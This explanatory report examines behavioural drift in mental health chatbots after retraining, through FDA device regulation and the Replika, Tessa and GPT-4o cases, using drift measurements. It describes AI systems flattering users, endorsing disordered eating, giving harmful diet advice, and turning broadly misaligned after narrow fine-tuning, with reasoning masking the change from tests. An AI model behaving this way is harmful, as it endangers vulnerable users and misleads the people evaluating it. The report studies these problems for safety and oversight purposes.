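# Regulating changes in behaviour when mental health chatbots are retrained

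## What is behavioural drift, and what do medical device regulators do?

Behavioural drift is a change in how a chatbot responds to the same kind of user or message after its maker alters the model, instructions or safeguards behind it. For example, suppose a woman who talks to ChatGPT every night tells it in August 2025 that she likes talking to it more than to real people. She sends the same message that autumn, after OpenAI, the company that runs ChatGPT, has retrained the model. This time the chatbot tells her in a friendly way that it is there to add to what other people give her and can't replace them, then asks what makes these conversations feel easier.

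The woman is invented, but the retraining was real and the reply follows an example that OpenAI published. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares two versions of GPT-5. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, an automated grader found the new version 97% compliant with OpenAI's guidelines, against 50% for the earlier one. For conversations with signs of psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, the score rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI chose test conversations that tended to draw out bad replies, so the scores don't represent ordinary chats. The earlier version dated from mid-August and OpenAI published the comparison on 27 October, so the change took at most about ten weeks. Most clinicians would probably welcome it. OpenAI did not need a medical device regulator's approval for this change, and would not have needed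 it for a change that lowered the scores.

### What a company changes when it updates a chatbot

A language model is a program that predicts text. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, describe it as a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, or parameters. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer runs a vast body of text through the network and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions of the next fragment of text. The result is a foundation model, a large general model that many companies can build on. To write a reply, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next fragments, draws one, appends it and repeats. At every turn, the software gives the model the whole conversation so far and any instructions from the company, all of which affects the reply.

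Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model to change how it behaves. The developer may train it on curated examples of good conversations, or have people rate sample replies and then adjust the model's parameters to favour the kind of reply that scored well. Another AI can also do the rating, following written principles. If the examples or ratings favour replies that mention friends and family, the model becomes more likely to mention them when it answers the woman's message. Because fine-tuning alters the model's parameters, it can affect any later conversation.

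A system prompt is a block of instructions, usually hidden from the user, that the company places before the conversation. Editing it changes the model's replies without changing its parameters. For example, an added instruction to keep replies short or avoid discussing medication takes effect as soon as the new prompt goes live.

Safety filters are separate programs that check text and block some of it. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, and says they automatically block replies contrary to the model's safety training. Some replies got through because the classifier underestimated how serious the content was, and the company was adjusting the thresholds. A stricter threshold catches more dangerous replies but presumably also blocks some harmless ones, for instance in a conversation about grief. OpenAI has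 also begun moving sensitive conversations from some models to others it considers safer, so a person in distress may get a different model from the one they started with.

A chatbot's persona is its stable manner, including its warmth, deference, humour and claimed role. Training and instructions together produce the persona, so a company can change it unintentionally by replacing the model while keeping the same prompt.

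Much of this can happen without the knowledge of the company that sells the product. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that model suppliers release new versions that fail in different ways, and that the documents a chatbot consults also change. Either can alter behaviour with no visible change to the product's own code. A small firm that rents its model from a large one may therefore ship a changed chatbot without changing anything itself, unless it keeps to one fixed version of the model (version pinning).

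A change in behaviour also may not show up in everyday conversations, so testing only those can miss it. When OpenAI added "safety summaries", a feature to help ChatGPT recognise risks of self-harm or violence that become clear only over time, it found in internal tests that everyday replies were broadly comparable with and without the feature.

### Telling drift from things that look like it

Behavioural drift occurs when something changes on the company's side and the same kind of message then gets a different kind of answer. The change can be deliberate or accidental, good or bad. OpenAI's October update counts, and so would an accidental increase in flattery. Three other things can look like drift.

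In medical device regulation, "drift" usually means data drift. The glossary of *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing that the US medical device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), wrote for its outside advisers, defines data drift as a change over time in the inputs that a model receives. The model itself stays the same. For example, a chatbot tested on adults with mild anxiety might, a year later, be used by teenagers in crisis who write in slang. The advisers had earlier suggested automated audits that compare incoming data with the original training data. Such an audit would not detect that the company had replaced the model if the same people kept sending the same messages.

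A chatbot's answers can also vary at random. Since the model draws each fragment of text by chance, an unchanged chatbot can give two different answers to the same question. Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models, also asked the same version twice. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), its answers differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. Any claim of drift has to show a change larger than this random variation. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) checked for this by having several chatbots score a list of presidential actions twice on one day, then again on later days to see whether the gap between scores widened. Scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores from the same day. After 25 days, the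 gap was between 0.46 and 0.62 points for four of the set-ups tested, and 1.0 for Mistral, which had changed its system. The same method could be used to test conversations about distress, but these numbers shouldn't be applied to them, because the subject was politics and some of the change may have come from news that the chatbots found on the web before the midterm elections.

The product's name is little help in spotting a change. The same paper on disposition drift summarises work by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using the same model name in the developer interface. OpenAI can update the model behind that name without changing the name. Between the two tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed.

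Lastly, a chatbot's behaviour can drift within a single long conversation even though the model has not changed. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent but, many messages later, give an answer that violates its safeguards. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) tested several models in conversations where a simulated patient's troubles gradually escalated, and found widespread violations of safety boundaries. These violations occurred sooner when the tester adapted its questions to the models' replies.

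The direction of drift seems to depend on the persona a chatbot starts with. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) prompted three models to adopt a cold persona, and over 100 turns all three became warmer and more human-like, moving back towards their defaults. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) started with three open models in their default persona and used a direction in their internal activity to measure how close they stayed to it. All three moved away from the default persona in therapy-like conversations where another AI played the user.

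Starting a new chat usually undoes this kind of slide, except for anything the product remembers between chats, but it doesn't undo an update. Retraining can also change how far a model slides. For example, OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 models stayed over 95% reliable in long, deliberately difficult conversations. A test that used only single messages would miss this kind of drift.

Users have almost no way to tell these apart. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) found that, in a Reddit community for people with AI companions, 22.22% of the discussion about models concerned personality changes within a supposedly stable version. Some of those changes may have come from an unannounced update, and others from a chance run of bad replies or a very long chat. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) notes that users typically have no record of what changed and no way to decline the change.

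### The products, and how many people use them for support

An authorised device is a product that a regulator has cleared or approved for a medical purpose. In mental health these are mostly digital therapeutics, software that treats a named condition, usually on prescription. By November 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none were for mental health. It had also authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices, none of which used AI. The agency asked its advisers to consider a hypothetical AI therapist, a prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who had refused ordinary therapy.

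Wellness apps are far more numerous. Their makers offer them for general wellbeing and don't claim that they treat or diagnose a disorder. The FDA notes that most mental health apps on the market are of this type and have had no review. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude are sold for any task. Dohnány and colleagues note that these fall outside the rules for medical software because their makers don't market them as medical products. Whether the rules apply depends largely on intended use, meaning the purpose for which the maker offers a product. All three kinds can run on the same foundation model, so retraining it once could in principle affect a patient with a prescription, the user of a mood app and someone using ChatGPT for help with a spreadsheet.

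The most solid estimate of how many US adults use chatbots for emotional support comes from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 5,119 adults from Pew's standing panel between 17 and 23 February 2026. One in ten reported using chatbots this way. About half of adults don't use chatbots at all, so the share among chatbot users is roughly one in five. The share is also about one in five among all adults under 30 (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

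Higher figures mostly come from broader questions or narrower groups. A poll by Elon University with The Washington Post, reported by Newsday, put the share of Americans at 27%, but it asked about "personal, emotional or social" queries and counted entertainment among them. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reported on a study of adults who already use generative AI. Nearly a third of them, and almost half of those in severe psychological distress, used it for mental health support, which included coping advice and other help. The figure for those in severe distress is more troubling for drift, since it suggests that people in the worst state are the most likely to be relying on a chatbot when it changes.

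For *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. Of these, 19.2% had used a chatbot for mental health advice, up from 13.1% in a similar survey a year earlier (The Washington Times, 2026). Two in five of those users did so at least monthly. Nearly all rated the advice as at least somewhat helpful, and 63.3% had told nobody about it. If the advice got worse after an update, often no parent or clinician would be in a position to notice.

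OpenAI's estimates come from its own traffic rather than from surveys, which depend on what people are willing to report. It estimates that in a given week about 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the two groups. Dohnány and colleagues cite 700 million weekly users for 2025, which would make each group about a million people. OpenAI warns that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in method can change the estimates a lot, and that its system flags some harmless conversations to catch the dangerous ones.

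### What a device regulator does

The FDA starts regulating medical devices before they go on sale, sorting them into three classes by risk. Class I devices, the lowest risk, must meet general requirements such as registration and quality control, and usually go on sale without prior review. Class III devices, the highest risk, need premarket approval, for which the maker must show that the device is safe and effective without relying on comparison to another device. Most devices in between take one of two routes. If a similar device is already legally on the market, the maker can show that the new one is as safe and effective. If there is none, the maker asks the FDA to classify the device as a new type, and the agency will probably attach special conditions, for example on clinical data or labelling.

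The evidence for mental health software generally includes a clinical trial. Participants often improve even when given a placebo, so makers typically assign them at random to either the real product or a sham version that looks the same and takes as much time but lacks the therapeutic element. The trial's length depends on the disorder and how long treatment is expected to last.

After a device goes on sale, its manufacturer must report certain harms and product faults to the FDA, while patients and clinicians may do so voluntarily. If the manufacturer changes the device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, the FDA generally expects to review the changed version before it is sold. The FDA gives the example of a prescription device whose manufacturer wants to sell it over the counter. This would likely require a new submission even if the device stayed the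 same, because instructions that work for a clinician may not work for a lay person.

This rule suits products that change every few years, but a chatbot can change every few weeks. A three-month trial in depressed patients could easily outlast the version it was designed to test. The chatbot's maker may not control the timing of changes either. The FDA notes in its briefing that such products can be built on foundation models that their suppliers intend to change quickly and that may fall outside device law altogether.

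It is also hard to know which changes are significant. Nobody can list every reply a chatbot might give, so the maker has to judge from samples, and experts disagree about how to grade them. The clinicians who graded replies for OpenAI agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable only 71 to 77% of the time.

If ChatGPT had been a medical device and regulators had strictly enforced the rules, people in crisis would have kept talking to the older, worse version during a months-long review of the October 2025 update. Letting updates through without review would mean that the evidence from the original trial described a chatbot that no longer exists. The FDA already allows one way to avoid both problems, called a predetermined change control plan. The maker lists future changes and the tests for each, and the FDA authorises the list together with the device.

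## What happened when companies changed chatbots people relied on?

Replika, Tessa and ChatGPT had no such plan, because none of them was an authorised medical device. Their makers could change them whenever they liked, and four changes between 2023 and 2026 caused enough trouble to be unusually well documented in public.

### Replika loses erotic role-play, February 2023

Replika is a companion app made by the US company Luka. Roughly half its users had a romantic relationship with their companion, and paying subscribers could exchange sexual messages with it, a feature known as erotic role-play. On 3 February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Luka had 20 days to meet the authority's requirements or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue.

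Luka tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for all users worldwide. The regulator was concerned about children in Italy, so Luka itself seems to have decided to cut the feature for adults elsewhere. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that Luka didn't alert users. Companions that used to reciprocate now replied "let's change the subject", and people didn't know why or how long it would last. Some users who had never paid for the feature also complained that their companion's personality had changed.

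On Reddit, people wrote that they were in crisis or heartbroken, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, seven weeks after the Italian order, Luka let anyone who had signed up before 1 February go back to their original companion, including erotic role-play.

### Tessa starts giving diet advice, 2023

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa to people at risk of an eating disorder. Tessa's designers wrote its replies in advance. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues had tested that version in a randomised trial with 700 women. Those who used it became less preoccupied with their weight and shape than women on a waiting list.

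Cass, the company that ran the software, added generative AI in an upgrade, which let Tessa compose answers nobody had written or checked. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, reported that Tessa had advised her to lose weight by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day. This is ordinary dieting advice, but it is dangerous for many of the people Tessa was meant to help. NEDA took the chatbot offline within about a day.

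Cass said publicly that NEDA's contract covered the upgrade, while NEDA said that nobody had told it about the change and that it would have refused. Users had no way of knowing that the chatbot was no longer the version tested in the trial. The public evidence consists mostly of screenshots, which show that Tessa could give this advice but not how often it did, or whether anyone followed it.

Taking Tessa offline also had a downside. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the shutdowns that affected especially vulnerable people. NEDA was closing its staffed helpline at about the same time.

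### OpenAI releases a flattering GPT-4o, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In one test reported by Bloomberg, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT's replies included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger", according to the newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

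The update combined several changes that OpenAI intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. In reinforcement learning, the part of fine-tuning that works from ratings, OpenAI combines several scores, called reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

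Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably made things worse, since people sometimes prefer agreeable replies. OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't describe any test that isolates the effect of one change.

The company had several chances to notice the problem before release:

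- Its offline tests, which run the model on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good, including those on behaviour. None of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although it had researchers working on emotional reliance.
- It ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version while the rest kept the old one. The people who tried the new version seemed to like it.
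- Expert testers, who chat with each new model to judge how it behaves, didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. Some were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI chose to act on the good numbers rather than the testers' unease, mainly because the users in the trial had responded well. It later described this as the wrong decision.

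OpenAI didn't announce the GPT‑4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. By Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt that night to limit the damage, then spent about 24 hours from Monday restoring the previous version. The episode lasted less than a week, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter account it published first, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In the fuller account of 2 May, it promised that personality problems could block a launch even when A/B tests looked good, and that it would announce subtle updates too. Neither account includes an estimate of how many people in distress received harmful replies.

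### GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o, August 2025

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, and users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. Many described GPT-4o as a friend or a substitute for a therapist and called its successors "cold" and "soulless". Nobody had tested these complaints until *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared the model generations clinically and concluded that they differed in something other than empathy.

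People relied on chatbots for work as well as companionship. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), Lai quotes people who had spent months building their work around GPT-4o's quirks and then lost the model without notice. One called this "a huge blow to business".

OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) explained that some of them had wanted more time to move their work over and had preferred the model's warmth. It said it had used their feedback to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and had added settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Given these changes, and because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February.

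The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people wanted the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that only paying subscribers had regained access to GPT-4o, so if OpenAI counted all users, most of those counted couldn't use it. And 0.1% of a user base in the hundreds of millions is still a few hundred thousand people.

This time OpenAI gave users fifteen days' notice. Anyone who moved to GPT-5.1 soon had to move again, because OpenAI retired that model from ChatGPT on 11 March, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

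### How much distress did the changes cause?

*The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models and Its Impact* (2025) quotes a Japanese user on the switch to GPT-5: "That bond is gone. I cried all morning." Such comments show that some people were very upset, but not how many or for how long, and the people who post them are unlikely to be typical.

To measure how Replika users reacted to the update, De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023 and used software to classify each one's emotional tone. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the update to 141 a day after it. Much of that increase came from people posting more overall, from 93 posts a day to 374. But the negative share also rose, from roughly a quarter to 38%, and stayed high for nearly a month. The researchers found no such rise in the same weeks of 2022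 or around a different Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor updates in general can easily explain it.

Posts containing phrases linked to poor mental health, such as "I feel alone", rose from 4 to 63 after the Replika update. Their share of all posts rose fivefold, but only from 0.13% to 0.65%. By comparison, 321 posts after the update mentioned a refund. Counting phrases is also a crude method. When the researchers read 100 posts related to serious mental health problems, only 34 explicitly mentioned the writer's own struggles, though nearly all of those blamed the changes to Replika.

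A later paper by the same group extended the work to GPT-5. According to a summary in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026), the researchers analysed 54,861 posts and ran seven surveys with 1,452 participants across the two updates. After both, people wrote more negatively, talked more in terms of loss and more often wanted the old version back.

Two studies of #Keep4o help to separate grief from other complaints. Lai analysed 1,482 posts and found signs of emotional attachment in about 27% of them, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts by theme. Around 15% were about people's experiences with GPT-4o, and a similar share were about how OpenAI had responded and whether users could trust the company. A good deal of the anger was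 therefore about how the company had behaved. Better notice or a longer transition might have reduced that anger, even if the model still had to be withdrawn.

The broadest data come from Do and colleagues, who compiled 30 events between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company changed or withdrew a chatbot that people used for companionship. For 19 of these, they compared Reddit activity in the 90 days before the event with the 14 days after, using about 7.1 million posts and comments. They also tracked forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to allow for background trends.

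On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10% when the change took effect, and the odds that it expressed stress rose by 6%. The odds of suicidal expression rose by 11.5%, but the plausible range ran from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. If 1% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, that increase would bring the share to about 1.1%. This is a small shift in a forum's language, but even a small real increase in suicidal thinking would matter a great deal.

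The effects varied widely between events. Some changes removed or restricted something people used to keep the relationship going, such as a particular model or kind of conversation. After these changes, the odds of suicidal expression, relative to the earlier trend, were 46% higher than after changes that left such things in place. The plausible range is wide, from 10% to 91%. The jump in loneliness was also larger when the company offered no practical help with the transition, such as a way to export conversations or temporary access to the old version. Companies offered no such help in 22 of the 30 events.

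These figures describe forums, not patients. People who post in a Replika forum are probably more attached to their companions than most users, and software that flags suicidal language can't diagnose anyone. Do and colleagues also included an event only if people lost access altogether or there was a documented backlash, so the sample leaves out updates that nobody minded.

Experiments give better evidence about cause, but so far they have tested only imagined updates. De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned 320 users of companion apps to different versions of a story in which their own companion was updated, then asked them to rate, on a 100-point scale, how much they would mourn the original. A second experiment, with 302 users, tested updates that made the companion more capable.

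| Imagined update | Average mourning score |
| --- | --- |
| First experiment: no change | 8 |
| First experiment: no change, with the option to go back | 16 |
| First experiment: companion turns cold | 51 |
| First experiment: companion turns cold, with the option to go back | 39 |
| Second experiment: no change | 14 |
| Second experiment: companion understands language and emotion better | 21 |
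| Second experiment: companion can talk to, and love, many more users at once | 40 |

The option to go back reduced mourning after a chatbot became colder, but mourning remained far higher than when nothing had changed. Offering the option when nothing had changed slightly increased mourning, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference. Mourning rose a little even when the chatbot simply became better at understanding people. People may not predict their own feelings well, so the numbers are more useful for comparing updates than for estimating how much anyone would grieve.

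It is unclear how serious such grief is. Replika users in another of the group's surveys felt closer to their companion than to a close friend, but the researchers recruited them from Replika forums, so they may not be typical. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies which concluded that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but that the evidence doesn't show true psychological attachment or a behavioural addiction. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review of what happens when companion chatbots change or disappear, also finds that the evidence doesn't establish emotional dependency on them as a clinical disorder. People can suffer without having a disorder, but a regulator weighing an update's benefits against its harms would need to know whether the typical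 result is a bad week or a depressive episode, and it can't learn that from these studies.

### Dangerous new behaviour and the loss of the old

An update can hurt people because the new behaviour is dangerous, as when Tessa gave diet advice to people at risk of an eating disorder or GPT-4o praised hunger. It can also hurt people because they have lost the old behaviour, even if the new one is harmless or better. When Replika began refusing to discuss sex, it felt like rejection to users who thought of the app as a partner.

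Safety improvements can easily harm users by taking away something they relied on. Safety or compliance with rules was a reason for 15 of the 30 events that Do and colleagues compiled. Five of those 15 narrowed what people could talk about with the chatbot, for example by blocking romance for teenagers, and the researchers judged that all five disrupted users' relationships with the chatbot. One of the five was the ChatGPT feature that moves sensitive conversations to a different model. Some users complained that it took them away from the model they preferred just when they were upset.

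Character.AI, a companion platform, faced legal pressure after a 14-year-old user's suicide and announced in October 2025 that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat. Some of these users found the loss of access highly distressing, though that doesn't make the ban a mistake. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *“Death” of a Chatbot*, expect such endings to become more common as new rules require companies to protect vulnerable users. They note that no platform has yet deliberately designed for these endings.

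Giving people the old version back, as Luka and OpenAI both did, is often the kindest response to a painful loss. But if the company changed the chatbot because the old version was dangerous, bringing it back would restore the danger. Advance notice and exported conversations are safer because they can ease the loss without keeping the old model running. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which warning people before ending an immersive conversation with an AI reduced their sense of loss.

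User feedback is a poor guide to which kind of harm has occurred. People in OpenAI's trial liked the sycophantic version, while people protested against changes that may have protected them or others. Users will notice if their chatbot turns cold and may post about it, but they may be delighted if it begins to agree with their delusions. Studies of Reddit posts therefore probably detect loss much better than dangerous behaviour. Do and colleagues, for instance, rated the April 2025 update as low on disruption to relationships because users kept the same model and features. That rating of disruption is reasonable, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the replies were.

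None of the four cases had a control group for clinical outcomes, so nobody knows whether the changes caused or prevented any depression, self-harm or relapse. OpenAI came closest, because its A/B test briefly had two groups of users talking to different versions of the same chatbot before the April 2025 launch. OpenAI says such tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, but they don't track how people feel a month later.

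## Why does retraining change more than intended, and can the change be measured?

In April 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT to make better use of user feedback, and the update also made it more flattering. Side effects like this are common because a language model has no separate part for tone, medical knowledge or caution, so training that improves one kind of reply can change others. Developers also have to train on things they can score or show in examples, instead of directly on what they want, such as good support for someone in distress. The model then also learns whatever else tends to come with high scores or appears in the examples.

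### Rewarding approval

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his family has turned against him and that he is going to cut them all off tonight. The model drafts two replies. One asks what happened and suggests waiting a few days. The other agrees that his family is toxic and praises his courage. The company scores each reply from 0 to 1 for safety and for how much users tend to like it, then adds the two scores. The cautious reply gets 0.9 for safety and 0.5 for approval, for a total of 1.4. The flattering reply gets 0.7 and 0.8, for a total of 1.5, so training makes replies like it more likely. If the company had given approval half the weight, the cautious reply would have scored higher, with 1.15 against 1.10.

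The numbers are invented, but training repeats a comparison like this over a vast number of replies. If the winning replies tend to agree with the user, the model becomes more likely to agree in general, even if nobody intended to reward flattery. That includes agreeing with someone who has decided to stop taking lithium.

OpenAI's explanation of the April update fits this pattern, though the episode can't show how much the user ratings contributed. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites earlier research in which training on human preferences made models seem more helpful but also made them less accurate. The paper's experiment tested whether a model becomes sycophantic even when nobody rates its replies.

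### Training for warmth

Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's 3,667 replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the content the same. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open models (8 to 70 billion parameters) on the rewritten replies. Then they asked the original and warm versions the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

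On average, warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points. The increase was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. In the paper's example, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, while the warmth-trained model sympathises and agrees.

People who turn to a chatbot for support are often sad, and some believe things that aren't true, for instance that nobody would miss them. The main experiment didn't test such beliefs, because the researchers wanted questions with clear right answers. But they found early evidence that warm models also agreed too readily when people asked for personal advice.

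Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These cold versions did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that warmth was the cause. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one drop for the smallest model, and they refused harmful requests about as often. A company that checked only knowledge, mathematics and refusals would probably have released the warm models.

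Asking for warmth in the system prompt, without retraining, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect. A prompt edit may therefore need the same tests as a new model.

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that warmth training also made models more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safeguards. This seems to conflict with Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that refusals were unchanged, though jailbreaks may be a harder test. The models were less vulnerable when Cheung and Yang changed the training conversations so that the user was disagreeable and the chatbot stayed warm while calming things down. How much warmth training weakens safeguards therefore seems to depend partly on which examples a company chooses.

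### Narrow training that spreads

Fine-tuning a model on one subject can change how it behaves on subjects the training didn't cover. Jerry Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained a model to write insecure computer code. The model then gave answers to unrelated questions such as that AI should enslave humanity. The same code had little effect when the training examples presented it as educational. Plausibly, the model learned what sort of assistant would write such code and then behaved like that assistant elsewhere.

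Kaplan ran a more controlled experiment with medical advice, fine-tuning two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each run used 6,000 medical questions with answers, and Kaplan varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. Kaplan then tested the models on other behaviour, including a set of questions on self-interest, meaning whether the model would seek or accept more resources, access or influence than its task needed.

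Qwen can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Kaplan tested the model with this setting on and off. The table shows how much less often it gave acceptable answers about self-interest than a model trained only on correct advice, and the share of new medical questions it answered with harmful advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | Self-interest drop, reasoning on (points) | Self-interest drop, reasoning off (points) | Harmful medical advice, reasoning on | Harmful medical advice, reasoning off |
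| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 0 | 5 | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | 1 | 15 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | 1 | 30 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | 9 | 36 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | 12 | 43 | 7% | 54% |

With reasoning on, Qwen looked almost unaffected until 90% of its training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, the same model had clearly changed at 50%. Even a few sentences of reasoning hid about four-fifths of the change in Qwen when 75% of the answers were harmful. Llama, which has no reasoning setting, dropped by 19 points at 75% and 31 points at 100%. Companies often shorten reasoning or turn it off to save time and money, so a chatbot could pass its safety tests with reasoning on and then behave worse once someone changes that setting.

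Training on correct advice alone also made the models refuse fewer harmful requests. Llama's refusal rate fell by 19 points, and Qwen's fell by 31 points with reasoning off. Kaplan hadn't planned these comparisons and used only 35 harmful requests, so the true sizes are uncertain. Still, a company that fine-tuned its chatbot on excellent counselling transcripts might weaken its refusals without noticing.

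### Traits hidden in harmless-looking data

Developers often train one model on text that another model wrote. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that this can pass on traits that don't appear in the text. They had a "teacher" model that preferred owls write sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on the numbers, and the student came to prefer owls too. Broadly harmful behaviour could spread in the same way.

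Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, tested how robust the effect is. They told a Qwen model to love a particular animal, had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers, and discarded any reply that contained anything other than numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without telling it about the animal. Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to questions such as what its favourite animal was. After training on numbers from the model told to love wolves, this rose to as much as 50.4%. When the researchers asked the questions without the system prompt used in training, the figure fell to 12.9%.

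LoRA, the method in the paper's title, is a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. The effect was strongest with a moderate number of extra parameters and disappeared when the researchers trained the whole model. They conclude that the effect is a fragile by-product of LoRA.

That conclusion may be too strong. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI models trained through the company's fine-tuning service. Ibrahim and colleagues write that this service adjusts all of a model's parameters, while Nief and colleagues note that OpenAI gives no details. If Ibrahim and colleagues are right, the effect can survive full fine-tuning in at least some models.

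Loving wolves is also a simple trait. According to Nature Asia, the original researchers acknowledged this and called for work on more complex traits. A habit of agreeing with delusions might or might not spread through innocent-looking text. A company can't rule this out by reading the training data, so it has to test the retrained model.

### Counting changed outcomes

The simplest test is to send the same fixed set of messages to both versions and count how often they do different kinds of thing. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define this drift statistic as the probability that two consecutive versions choose different outcomes for the same request:

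D = Pr[ g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x) ]

Here x is a request, and g is the kind of outcome a version produces for it, such as answering, refusing or escalating to a person. In practice, D is the share of test messages on which the outcomes differ.

For example, a company sends 1,000 crisis messages to both versions of its chatbot. The new version answers 30 messages that the old one escalated to a counsellor, and escalates 10 that the old one answered. The other 960 outcomes match, so D is 4%. Comparing only the totals would show 20 fewer escalations, not the 40 changed outcomes. As Abbas and colleagues point out, a D above zero isn't necessarily bad, since the update may have improved the outcomes, but the comparison identifies the 40 messages that someone should read.

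D also has to exceed the model's random variation. If the old version's results differ on 3% of messages when the company runs the test twice, a D of 4% is weak evidence that anything has changed.

A more serious weakness is that D does not measure the content of answers. Tessa's scripted replies and its later diet advice would both count as answers, so D would not detect the change. D might also have missed the effects of warmth training, since the warm models got more facts wrong but refused about as often as the originals. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend scoring content as well.

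### One model name, two months apart

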